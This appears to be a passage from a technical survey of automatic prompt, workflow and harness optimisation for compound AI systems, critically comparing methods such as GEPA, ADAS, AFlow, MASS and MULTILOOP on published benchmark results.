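Independent tests in 2026 have confirmed that GEPA can produce large gains, but have not shown that it is generally better than MIPROv2. *PrefPO* (2026), which introduces a competing optimiser, compared the methods on nine reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. MIPROv2 averaged 87.3%, GEPA 87.0%, TextGrad 85.0% and the new optimiser 87.5%.

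In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) compared GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2. They had no optimiser of their own to promote, and they fixed their hypotheses and measurements before the main runs. They ran each optimiser three times with Claude Haiku 4.5, allowing 500 model calls per run and no worked examples in the prompts. On HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 19.3% to 53.6% with GEPA, 51.7% with TextGrad and 40.6% with MIPROv2. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, none of the three improved on the original prompt, which already scored 90.8%.

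The ranking on HotpotQA depended on the token limit for answers. Han and Kim first set it to 200 tokens, which cut off 47% of the answers from MIPROv2's prompts before they gave a result, compared with 27.5% for GEPA's. When they retested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, MIPROv2 scored 63.9%, GEPA 62.2% and TextGrad 54.9%.

The answers had become longer because the new prompts led the model to reason first, even though nearly all of those prompts kept the original instruction to output only a JSON object (a structured data format). Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately, but it probably explains much of the gain. DSPy's bootstrapped examples had encouraged the same kind of reasoning in the answer field three years earlier.

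*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tests GEPA on two open models that reason by default, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, GEPA made no significant difference for DeepSeek and returned the original one-line prompt for Qwen. Both models already scored about 82 out of 100 with that prompt, and a handwritten prompt lowered their scores slightly. On the competition problems of MATH-500, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. Both gains are statistically significant, although each comes from a single optimisation run.

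In the DeepSeek run on MATH-500, GEPA's first rewrite asked for only the final answer, in a box, with exact values instead of decimals. The second built on the first by adding the expected format for multiple-choice answers and some reminders about the mathematics. GEPA rejected two further proposals after trying them on a few problems. It accepted a third, which did well on some problems but had a lower average, and finally chose the second rewrite. Giummarra and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to answers being in the form that the marking program accepted. That is useful to a developer whose software reads the answers, but the model had not become much better at mathematics.

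They also estimated how much of a validation gain could be luck. If an optimiser tries $k$ prompts that are all equally good and keeps the one with the highest score on $n$ questions, the apparent gain will be roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with $\sigma = 0.181$, $n = 100$ and $k = 9$, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's validation gain was only 1.3 points, and the score on new questions fell slightly. On MATH-500, luck could account for about 3.4 points, but the validation gain was 6.0, and most of it carried over to the test. The formula is only a rough guide, since an optimiser's prompts are related to each other.

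In both studies, each HotpotQA question came with the paragraphs needed to answer it, so the system made one model call and no searches. The studies therefore don't test GEPA's strongest results, which came from systems that had to find the documents themselves.

### Fewer rollouts, or more at once

GEPA's full validation runs become a problem when rollouts are scarce. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested optimisers on five models and seven tasks, with only 250 calls per run. GEPA returned the original prompt unchanged in 86% of its 105 runs, because its first validation pass can use several hundred calls. Its average score was 59.9, barely above the original prompt's 59.0 and below MIPROv2's 61.0. When GEPA did return a new prompt, it scored more than a point below the original only 7% of the time, compared with 27% for MIPROv2's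 new prompts.

Liu and colleagues' own method, BudgetAPO, averaged 63.5. It measures how much scores vary on 16 questions, then compares prompts on 10 to 30 questions, using more for noisier tasks. They chose a budget that suits their method, but 250 calls is a realistic limit for somebody who pays for each one. A developer with so few rollouts should at least give GEPA a much smaller validation set.

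*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) postpones full validation until it has built a pool of 100 prompts, using only the quick test on a few training questions. It then fully validates 20 of them. One version picks the 20 at random, and the other uses a small neural network to predict which prompts will do well. Neither version was consistently better, but one or the other scored highest in seven of ten pairings of model and task when GEPA was allowed 30 full validations.

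GEPA's developers have since changed its loop so that each step can extend several parents, with several rewrites of each, and test them all in parallel (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026, *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop*). With two parents and two rewrites of each, a mathematics run took 4.1 hours instead of 7.7. For the same number of rollouts, the best parallel settings scored 72.1% on the LiveBench-Math test questions, where the original loop scored 68.9%. On HoVer they reached 60.0%, compared with 49.0% for the original loop. These settings were picked by their test scores, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated, but most of the other settings also matched or beat the original loop.

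On LiveBench-Math, the original loop's score dropped by nine points between validation and test, while a parallel version with two parents and four rewrites of each dropped by only two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that proposing several prompts before checking the validation scores again makes the search less likely to overfit the validation set.

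## Can the layout and code of a system be optimised too?

Most of the optimisers described so far keep the layout the developer chose. GEPA can rewrite the prompt for the second query many times, but the system will still make exactly two searches. Backpropagation has the same limit, because there is no derivative for adding an operation. If the two-hop system needs a module that checks its answers, the developer has to add it.

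Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. Software proposes a design, trains and tests it, and uses the result to propose another. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) takes this as a model for compound systems, and says that the best convolutional networks now come from such searches. *Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) draws a warning from the same history. Researchers at first concentrated on search methods, but later work argued that the choice of which designs to allow could matter as much or more.

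A compound system's layout is harder to evaluate than a neural network's design. Gradient descent can train any network whose operations are differentiable, so the trained network's score is a reasonable measure of its design. A new layout for a compound system usually starts with untuned prompts, so a low score may be due to either the layout or the prompts.

Some methods search over layouts numerically. For example, Lee and colleagues describe GPTSwarm, which gives each possible connection between agents a probability and adjusts the probabilities with REINFORCE. GPTSwarm can switch connections on and off, but it can't add a new kind of module. The methods below use a language model to write the changes.

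### Do more components help?

Adding modules is the easiest way to change a layout, but it often makes a system worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common components: planning instructions, tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B averaged an overlap score of 0.233 out of 1 over ten runs with tools alone, and 0.177 with all five components. It solved 43% of school mathematics problems with tools, reasoning and reflection, but 24% with all five.

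Part of this effect is selection, because the best of 32 combinations on 100 questions will nearly always beat any one combination chosen in advance. Tools alone scored 0.284 in the run that first singled them out, well above their ten-run average. When Liu left that run out, tools alone were still ahead, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046).

Extra components lower the scores of stronger models less. In a single run with Llama 3.1 70B, the best combination scored 0.441 and all five components together scored 0.372. With Claude Haiku 4.5, scores for one to five components ranged only from 0.395 to 0.398, so the extra components used more tokens but barely changed the score.

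The components also interact. In the first run with the 8B model, tools alone scored 0.284 on HotpotQA. Adding reflection lowered the score to 0.212 and adding the reasoning format lowered it to 0.217, but adding both gave 0.271. A search that adds one component at a time can therefore misjudge a combination. Still, a statistical model with one fixed effect per component explained 92% of the variation, so testing components separately is a reasonable start.

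Many layouts run several copies of the same model and combine their outputs. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, prove limits on what this can achieve. In their theory, an output is a list of amounts, such as how many references a bibliography has on each topic and how many of them are invented. The designer can steer each copy only through coarse instructions, and the model has limits of its own. Combining outputs can produce something that no single copy would produce on request only if it does at least one of these things:

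- **Feasibility expansion:** the result is beyond the ability of any single copy. Suppose the model always invents one reference for every ten genuine ones. If two copies invent different ones, keeping only the references that appear on both lists removes the inventions.
- **Support expansion:** the result covers more kinds of content than any of the outputs that went into it, as when the designer joins a list on one topic to a list on another.
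- **Binding set contraction:** each output is up against one of the model's limits, and the result is not. If the model's lists can favour either topic by at most three to one, two lists at opposite extremes combine into a balanced one.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, although stronger versions are both necessary and sufficient. The theory assumes that every copy produces the best output for its instructions, so it doesn't cover the benefit of voting when copies make random mistakes.

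### ADAS: a model that writes agents

Hu and colleagues call their field Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS, and their method Meta Agent Search. A language model, the meta agent, writes each new system as Python code:

1. Start an archive with known designs, such as step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism and debate, along with their scores.
2. Show the meta agent the archive and ask for an interesting new design, first in words and then as code. The meta agent reviews its design twice.
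3. Run the new system on validation questions. If the code fails, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. Add the system and its score to the archive, and go back to step 2.

The meta agent only has to write one function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer. In DSPy, the programmer writes this part.

One test used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from examples how to transform a coloured grid. The best system after 25 rounds wrote five candidate programs, collected comments on each from four critics with different roles, revised each program three times and combined the best three. It used up to 41 model calls per puzzle and, with GPT-3.5, solved 13.7% of the puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed system. Hu and colleagues chose their top systems by score on the 60 test puzzles, so the lead is probably somewhat inflated.

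They also ran 30 rounds on each of four question-answering benchmarks, again with GPT-3.5 doing the tasks.

| Task | Best hand-designed system | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
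| GPQA (science) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains are large on reading and mathematics, but about the size of the margin of error on the other two tasks. One search cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on each of the other tasks, mostly for running the candidates.

Hu and colleagues believe the archive lets later designs build on earlier ones, and they trace the feedback mechanism of the best ARC system to ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the archive helps on the four question-answering benchmarks, running three searches for each setting. Showing the meta agent every earlier design gave an average test score of 52.2, compared with 49.0 for the best of the initial designs. Showing it only the seven initial designs, so it could not learn from its own attempts, gave 55.9. Showing it the seven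 best designs so far gave 55.2. On MGSM, the full archive improved on the initial designs by less than 3 points, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported a gain of 14.

El and colleagues also asked when a search pays for itself. Suppose the search costs $C_0$, the old system costs $c$ per question and is right with probability $a$, and the new one costs $c'$ and is right with probability $a'$. The two have the same cost per correct answer after

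$$n = \frac{C_0}{c\,a'/a - c'}$$

questions. For example, if a $300 search raises accuracy from 60% to 72% and the cost per question from 10 to 11 cents, the break-even point is 30,000 questions. If the new system costs 12 cents, the search never pays for itself. In the experiments, the break-even point was about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, and no search paid for itself on the other two tasks. This measure treats a wrong answer as wasted money and nothing worse, so it undervalues accuracy wherever mistakes do harm.

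### AFlow: a tree of small changes

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, had already blamed the ever-growing list of past designs for ADAS's inefficiency. AFlow arranges the history as a tree instead. Each node is a complete workflow in Python, and each branch is one change to it. For up to 20 rounds, AFlow does the following:

1. Select a workflow from among the best so far and the original one.
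2. Show Claude 3.5 Sonnet the workflow, the changes already tried on it, whether they helped, and a log of wrong answers. Ask for one change to the code or a prompt.
3. Run the new workflow five times on the validation questions.
4. Record the outcome with the parent workflow, so that later attempts can avoid a change that failed.

Zhang and colleagues call the last step backpropagation, its usual name in tree search, but it involves no derivatives. AFlow selects workflow $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

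$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $n$ is the number of workflows to choose from, $s_{\max}$ is the best score, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.4. With scores in percentage points, three workflows at 90, 88 and 80 have chances of about 61%, 31% and 8%. The weakest still gets an occasional turn, which is useful when a change helps only in combination with another.

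AFlow also has a smaller space to search than ADAS. It keeps the model, temperature and output format fixed, and its optimiser can use ready-made operators, such as taking a vote or reviewing and revising an answer. These operators help but aren't essential. On GSM8K, AFlow scored 93.5% with them and 93.1% without them, when its search produced a step similar to voting.

With GPT-4o mini doing the tasks, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks. The best hand-designed method, a majority vote over five answers, averaged 76.0, and a single call averaged 72.8. ADAS averaged 67.2, below a single call. Zhou and colleagues later found that ADAS beat step-by-step reasoning by over 4 points. Both teams were promoting methods that compete with ADAS.

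The workflows were also cheap to run. On the HumanEval programming test, AFlow's workflow scored 94.7% for a total of 5 cents, while the majority vote scored 91.6% for 18 cents. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that 20 rounds of AFlow's search cost about $44.

Some of the improvements had little to do with layout. In one search on mathematics problems, one successful change was to instruct the model to put its final answer in a box, the same kind of formatting instruction GEPA found on MATH-500.

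### MASS: prompts before layout

Zhou and colleagues argue that both ADAS and AFlow neglect prompts. On a mathematics benchmark, they found that optimising one agent's prompt raised accuracy more per token than adding agents with default prompts. Most layouts also didn't help. On HotpotQA, debate between agents added 3%, and the other additions made no difference or lowered the score. Their method, Multi-Agent System Search (MASS), therefore has three stages:

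1. **Prompts for each block.** MIPRO optimises the prompts of a single agent, then those of the smallest version of each building block, such as two agents and a third that debates their answers.
2. **Layout.** MASS samples ten layouts with up to ten agents each, favouring the blocks that did best in stage 1, and tests each layout three times.
3. **Prompts for the whole system.** MIPRO optimises all the prompts in the best layout together.

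In stage 2, the influence of a block is its score divided by the single agent's score. The block's chance of being included grows exponentially with that ratio, so a block with a ratio of 1.03 is about 2.7 times as likely to be included as one with 0.98. The blocks always appear in the same order (summarise, reflect, debate, aggregate), which keeps the search small but rules out unusual designs.

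The table shows averages for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the six tasks for which Zhou and colleagues report results for every method. They kept the cost per question similar across methods.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, one agent | 64.6 |
| ADAS | 69.9 |
| AFlow | 71.7 |
| MASS | 76.9 |

AFlow's instructions didn't work properly with Gemini, so it had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its optimiser, which makes that comparison only approximate. Zhou and colleagues report that the search cost about as much for MASS as for competing methods. MASS can finish sooner because the tests within each of its first two stages can run in parallel, while ADAS and AFlow need each result before they can propose the next design.

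The gain from each stage is hard to interpret. Over all eight tasks, the score rose from 65.3 to 78.8, and Zhou and colleagues attribute about 6 points of this to stage 1, 3 to stage 2 and 2 to stage 3. But the 6 points are the difference between the best block and a single agent, both with optimised prompts, so they include the benefit of having several agents. Only 2 or 3 points remain for optimising the single agent's prompts. A test on HotpotQA is better evidence for the order of the stages, because searching for a layout without first optimising the prompts gave a worse result.

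### Updating prompts and layout together

Optimising in stages risks choosing the wrong layout. Suppose layout A scores 60 with rough prompts and 64 with good ones, while layout B scores 58 and 70. A search that settles the layout while the prompts are still rough will choose A. Nair, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this workflow rank inversion in *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*. MASS reduces the risk by tuning each block first, but a block's best prompt may change once the block is part of a larger system.

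The SWORD method keeps a pool of layouts built from eight general roles, such as planner, critic and validator. In every round, it scores all the layouts on 30 training examples and keeps the best few. For each layout it keeps, it takes the example with the worst score, works out which agents contributed to the error and rewrites their prompts. A language model then proposes new layouts to replace the rest of the pool. The written feedback includes the size of the change each prompt needs (a major rewrite, a moderate update or a small adjustment), which is roughly equivalent to the step size that TextGrad lacks.

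Nair and colleagues tested SWORD on predicting user ratings and whether people wear masks in an epidemic. They report that it cost $4 to $6 per dataset and did significantly better than optimising only the prompts, only the layout, or the two in stages. They describe SWORD as the first method to optimise prompts and layout continuously. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as optimising both, since ADAS and AFlow could already change prompts as well as code, although neither has a separate prompt optimiser. SWORD drops its lowest-scoring layouts in each round, so it could still lose a layout that needed better prompts.

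### Rewriting the whole harness

By 2026, coding agents could read, run and edit large programs, so researchers began to let them rewrite a system's entire harness. Yoonho Lee and colleagues introduced one such method in *Meta-Harness* (2026). According to *HERO* (2026), which uses it as a baseline, a coding agent reads earlier harnesses' source code, execution traces and scores, then writes new harnesses. It can change the prompts, the memory, the order of model calls and how the system checks its work, but not the model's weights. In *HERO*'s version, GPT-5 wrote three harnesses per round for 4 to 11 rounds.

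*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that, on a text-classification task, Meta-Harness found a harness that was more accurate on average than several earlier methods and used less context. In the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to edit its own harness while solving the tasks got comparable results without an outside model.

Gottesman, Yona and colleagues (2026) asked in *MULTILOOP* whether this approach can repair a system of several agents. They used DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 questions that take many searches to answer. In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator splits each question into parts and sends them to subagents, which search, read web pages and run code. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions, and a coding agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro edited the harness for ten rounds. The coding agent learned from only ten questions, all of which the original systems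 had got wrong. The table gives the percentage of the other 890 questions that each system answered fully correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

| System | Original | Whole harness optimised | Only prompts optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with tools | 68.7 | 65.5 | – |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 67.3 | 71.9 | 64.6 |

Optimisation made the single agent worse. Gottesman and colleagues traced the drop to one edit, which cut off every tool's output after 30,000 characters. The edit did not generalise from the ten training questions to the rest of the benchmark.

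Changing only the prompts also seems to have caused overfitting. The orchestrator sent out fewer subagents, each worked for longer, and 46% of them hit the 30-step limit, up from 19% originally.

The best harness improved the multi-agent system by 4.6 points but raised the average cost per question from $4.25 to $7.15. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Testing a harness on the ten training questions cost between $104 and $213, so ten rounds cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000, excluding the coding agent.

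The coding agent was free to redesign the system, but apart from adding a tool for downloading files, it mostly changed instructions and error messages. The final jump in the score came from refining that tool and from stricter rules on the format of answers. One rule was that "any extra text, explanations, or context will cause the test to FAIL". This suits the benchmark better than it would suit most users.

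Gottesman and colleagues also sorted the failures on the training questions by type. Badly composed answers became less common, but poor orchestration, such as having subagents do interdependent steps in parallel, did not. Better models may be more likely to address this problem. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve another agent's harness, found that newer releases generally do it better.

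## When do the gains hold up in practice?

In the last section, the same coding agent improved one system's harness and made another's worse. Most published results give little evidence of how common each outcome is, because an optimiser's developers usually test it on a few systems they set up themselves. Several studies from 2026 vary the system, the model or the settings and measure how the gain changes.

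### One optimiser, many systems

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, tested prompt optimisation on nine tasks, three each in reasoning, programming and tool calling (choosing the right function and filling in its inputs). Their main optimiser was a version of GEPA that improves one agent's prompt at a time, using the result of the whole run and a record of what that agent did. They applied it to a single agent and to four kinds of team:

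- **Independent:** the agents work separately and take a majority vote.
- **Sequential:** each agent passes its output to the next.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator hands out subtasks and combines the results.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents exchange messages once, then vote or, for programming, keep the program that does best in tests.

The table shows average scores over the nine tasks.

| Layout | Before | After | Change | Tasks better / same / worse |
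|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 | 7 / 1 / 1 |
| Independent | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 | 4 / 2 / 3 |
| Sequential | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 | 4 / 2 / 3 |
| Centralised | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 | 5 / 2 / 2 |
| Decentralised | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 | 3 / 6 / 0 |

The single agent gained the most, but it also started lowest, and even after optimisation it scored below every unoptimised team.

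Bai and Shi also ran the optimiser on systems built with several popular frameworks. Averaged over the five layouts, scores rose on seven of the nine tasks. They fell by 0.8 points on MATH (competition mathematics) and by 2.0 on SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software). Tool-calling tasks gained 4.3 points on average, programming 3.7 and reasoning 1.3. Bai and Shi suggest that optimisation works better when each agent's behaviour is easy to specify and check. A function call has a fixed format and a program either passes its tests or doesn't, whereas later agents can easily discard or distort an improved step in an argument. This is plausible, although most of the programming gain comes from one benchmark, APPS, which rose by 10 points.

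The largest gain was 24 points on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, where a sequential team built with the CrewAI framework improved from 60 to 84. But when Bai and Shi built a sequential team with another framework, LangGraph, it scored 84 before optimisation and 80 afterwards. The pattern was similar on APPS, where the CrewAI team rose from 62 to 80 and the LangGraph team from 82 to 84. The biggest gains therefore seem to come from repairing a system that started out working badly.

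The largest drop was 16 points, from 76 to 60, for independent agents on MATH. Bai and Shi think that prompts revised without coordination may have cancelled out each other's improvements. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The SWE-Bench scores are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 test tasks, so a change of 3.3 points would be a single task.

### Message formats and team size

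The format of the messages between agents also affected the gain. GEPA raised the average score on HotpotQA and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by 1.6 points with free-form messages and by 4.3 points with a fixed JSON format. A version of MIPRO raised it by 0.1 and 6.3 points, respectively.

Bai and Shi conclude that structured messages allow larger gains from optimisation. However, the JSON format also lowered the score before optimisation, from 21.1 to 17.9. After GEPA, the JSON systems scored 22.1 and the free-form ones 22.8, so most of the JSON systems' larger gain only recovered the points lost by switching format. With MIPRO, the JSON systems finished ahead, by 24.1 to 21.3.

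Gains shrank as teams grew. On the same two benchmarks, the average change was +2.4 points with two agents, +0.6 with four, −0.9 with eight and −2.1 with ten. Much of this decline comes from the centralised team on HotpotQA, which gained 5 points with two agents but lost 12 with ten, falling from 17 to 5. Without that team, the averages are about +2.0, +2.0, +0.3 and −0.7.

The decentralised team of four agents gained 12 points on HotpotQA, mainly because it started from an unusually low score of 20. The teams of two, eight and ten agents started between 28 and 30, and all four teams finished between 30 and 34. A large gain can therefore be due to an unluckily low baseline as much as to a good prompt.

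### Optimisers designed for teams

Optimising one agent at a time ignores the effect of its new prompt on the others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, score a new prompt by its effects at three points in the system:

$$R = 0.4\,W_{\text{own}} + 0.4\,W_{\text{next}} + 0.2\,W_{\text{final}}$$

Each $W$ is the share of sample questions on which an evaluator model prefers the new output to the old one. The three terms cover the agent's own output, the outputs of the agents that receive it, and the system's final answer. Suppose a new prompt improves an agent's own output on 8 of 10 questions, the next agent's output on 3 and the final answer on 2. Its score is 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.48. A prompt that improves them on 6, 7 and 5 questions respectively scores higher, at 0.62, even though it improves the agent's own output on fewer questions.

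MASPO saves cases in which an agent's output improved but the next agent's output or the final answer did not, and shows them to the optimiser model. It also revises each agent's prompt several times and discards old scores, because a prompt that worked well with the other agents' earlier prompts may no longer work well with their new ones. The method needs about 50 sample questions, but not their correct answers.

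Wang and colleagues tested MASPO on six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, with Qwen3 8B as the agents and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the optimiser and evaluator. A sequential team improved from 65.3 to 70.4, and a hierarchical one from 68.3 to 71.1. On average, MASPO beat the best competing optimiser by about 2.9 points. When Qwen3 8B optimised itself, the sequential team reached 67.7, so roughly half the gain depended on the stronger model. MASPO still reached 69.7 when the starting prompts were written for the wrong kind of task.

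*CEPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's prompt into two parts. The first is a coordinator prompt, shared by all agents, with rules for working together, such as how to flag unsupported claims. The second is an executor prompt for the agent's own job. CEPO uses an existing optimiser to improve the coordinator prompt, then the executor prompts. One edit to the coordinator prompt changes the behaviour of all the agents consistently.

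Kim and colleagues tried CEPO with three general prompt optimisers on a five-agent system that answers questions about long documents. The optimisers alone made the system worse in 7 of 15 combinations of optimiser and benchmark, but with CEPO they improved it in all 15. The best version raised the average score from 65.2 to 69.5. On a second document system, CEPO raised the average from 70.0 to 72.7.

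CEPO's advantage over the unoptimised document system grew from 3.9 points with two agents to 6.9 with five, whereas gains in MAS-PromptBench shrank as teams grew. The CEPO result comes from one system on one benchmark, but it suggests that the decline in MAS-PromptBench is partly due to a weakness of current optimisers.

When Kim and colleagues combined CEPO with MASPO, the average score on five of MASPO's benchmarks was 73.9, compared with 72.9 for MASPO alone and 68.8 for the original system. The one-point difference is hard to interpret because their figures for MASPO alone match those in the MASPO paper, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the optimiser model, while their own runs used GPT-5 mini.

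### TextGrad's conflicting results on HotpotQA

Two papers disagree about whether TextGrad helps on HotpotQA. Agrawal and colleagues used it as a baseline for GEPA and found that it greatly improved the system's score. Chen and colleagues, who proposed Textual Equilibrium Propagation, report that TextGrad lowered the system's score well below its unoptimised level.

| | Agrawal and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
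|---|---|---|
| Before TextGrad | 38.0 | 33.9 |
| After TextGrad | 62.3 | 24.9 |
| Model | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Modules with prompts | Two summarisers, query writer, answer writer | Question rewriter, information extractor, hint generator, answer writer |
| Training / validation / test questions | 150 / 300 / 300 | 1,000 / 250 / 100 |
| Scoring | Apparently right or wrong | Word overlap (F1) |

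The GEPA paper's HotpotQA scores look like counts of correct answers because they are all multiples of 1/300. F1, by contrast, gives partial credit for words the answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "7 October 1968" and the system writes "Thom Yorke was born on 7 October 1968", three of its eight words match, and the F1 score is 2 × 3 / (8 + 3) = 0.55. Strict right-or-wrong marking would give it 0.

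The scoring rule alone cannot explain why the second system did worse, because an answer never scores lower on F1 than on exact match. But both rules penalise wordy answers, so TextGrad could have gained many points in one system by prompting for short answers and lost many in the other by prompting for explanations.

Chen and colleagues attribute TextGrad's weakness to feedback that degrades over long chains. This explanation is also incomplete, because both systems have four modules with prompts. Their modules do different jobs, though, and in MAS-PromptBench, changing only the layout moved GEPA's effect on HotpotQA from +13 points to −9. The model may also matter, because GPT-4.1 Mini is newer and may follow detailed instructions better.

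The low score looks like one result reported three times, because all three papers give exactly the same figure and Chen and colleagues took their set-up from Wu and colleagues. Han and Kim also found a large gain from TextGrad, although their system made only one model call. TextGrad can help on this benchmark, but a developer cannot assume that it will help in a particular pipeline. Running the same TextGrad code on both pipelines with both models would show which difference matters.

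### Choices made before optimisation starts

Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* that the gains depend heavily on choices that papers rarely discuss. The team, which includes all three developers of Trace, used Trace's OptoPrime optimiser to study three of these choices separately.

Whether the gains hold up depends partly on the starting code. In two tasks from MLAgentBench, a language model improves a program that trains a prediction model for an online competition. Nie and colleagues started with either a single function or several smaller ones, with equivalent instructions. On Spaceship Titanic, which involves predicting what happened to the passengers of a fictional ship, the best of five runs with several functions beat 86.6% of human submissions, compared with 72.7% for the single function. On house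 prices, the single function did better, beating 75.6% of submissions compared with 54.6% for several functions. The average accuracies on Spaceship Titanic were nearly the same, at 79.65% and 79.69%, but on a crowded leaderboard a tiny difference in accuracy can move an entry past many others.

Another choice is how much of a run the optimiser sees before each update. Nie and colleagues had a model write programs to play eight Atari games. In one version, the model revised the program after every move, using only the immediate reward. In the other, it saw a longer stretch of play before each revision. The longer stretch worked better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while revising after every move worked better in Freeway, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest. In Space Invaders, the player has to coordinate movement with shots that take time to land, so it makes sense that seeing more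 play would help.

Their third experiment, on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, varied the number of examples per update. Using one example gave the best test accuracy on three tasks, using three was best on another three, and using five was best on the remaining two. On movie recommendations, accuracy was 88.9% with one example, 68.3% with three and 81.0% with five. On questions about cause and effect, it was 37.5%, 40.8% and 53.1%. The number of updates was the same for every batch size, so larger batches saw more examples but still often did worse. With only three runs per setting, some of these rankings are uncertain.

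Nie and colleagues then varied all three choices together while optimising an agent's harness. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness code, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agent on command-line tasks. They started with one file or four modules, showed the optimiser 1, 5 or all 35 training tasks at a time, and included 10%, 50% or 100% of each trace. The 18 resulting harnesses solved between 5 and 12 of 15 test tasks from TBLite, the benchmark that also supplied the training tasks. On a harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, they solved between 2 and 6 of 15. The harness that solved 12 tasks on TBLite solved only 4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

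They conclude that harness optimisation is sensitive to all three choices, but tests on 15 tasks are too small to establish this. The average harness solved 53% of the TBLite tasks. If all 18 were equally good and every task were an independent trial with that chance of success, the standard deviation of their scores would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{15}} \approx 0.13$$

The actual standard deviation was 0.11. All the harnesses faced the same tasks, which should make chance differences somewhat smaller than the formula implies, so some of the variation may be real. Still, the experiment gives little indication of which settings are best.

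### A rule for dividing the context

The number of tasks and the length of the traces compete for space in the text that the optimiser reads. Nie and colleagues estimate its length in tokens by adding up three parts:

$$\text{length} \approx a + B\,t + B\,L\,s$$

Here $B$ is the number of tasks and $L$ is the number of steps shown from each. The current code takes up $a$ tokens, the fixed text for each task (such as its instructions) takes up $t$, and each step takes up $s$. On TBLite, the chosen $L$ was about eight, or two-thirds of $t/s$.

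The same fraction was then applied to DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The fixed text for one task is as long as about 76 steps, so the rule gives about 51 steps to show. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, the closest combination tested had four tasks with 48 steps each. A developer needs only about ten trial runs to estimate these lengths.

Nie and colleagues compared the rule's choice with two other combinations at each of five budgets. The rule's choice scored best at three budgets and within 0.008 of the best at the other two. Its average shortfall was 0.003, compared with 0.029 for always showing the longest traces and 0.031 for always showing the most tasks. The rule worked less well in the other direction, from DeepSWE to TBLite, where its average shortfall was 0.038, still smaller than those of the two simpler strategies.

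This is a promising start, though picking a good combination was fairly easy with only three at each budget. A larger budget also improved the score only slightly on DeepSWE, where the rule's choice scored 0.229 with 60,000 tokens and 0.267 with eight times as many. Nie and colleagues hope that research will eventually produce dependable defaults for these choices, like Adam for neural networks.

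### Do stronger models leave less to gain?

A better prompt helps less if the model already understands the task. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested four kinds of optimiser, including GEPA, on Qwen3.8-flash, a recent reasoning model. None produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. The model had already solved all 60 problems in a competition mathematics set. On 190 GPQA science questions, GEPA tried 28 prompt rewrites and accepted none.

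Yang and Li argue that prompt optimisation can help when a model misunderstands the format and rules, but not when it lacks knowledge or runs out of space for its answer. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, for example, every optimiser got the minimum score. Their argument fits the MATH-500 results of Giummarra and colleagues, where most of GEPA's gain came from putting answers in the expected form.

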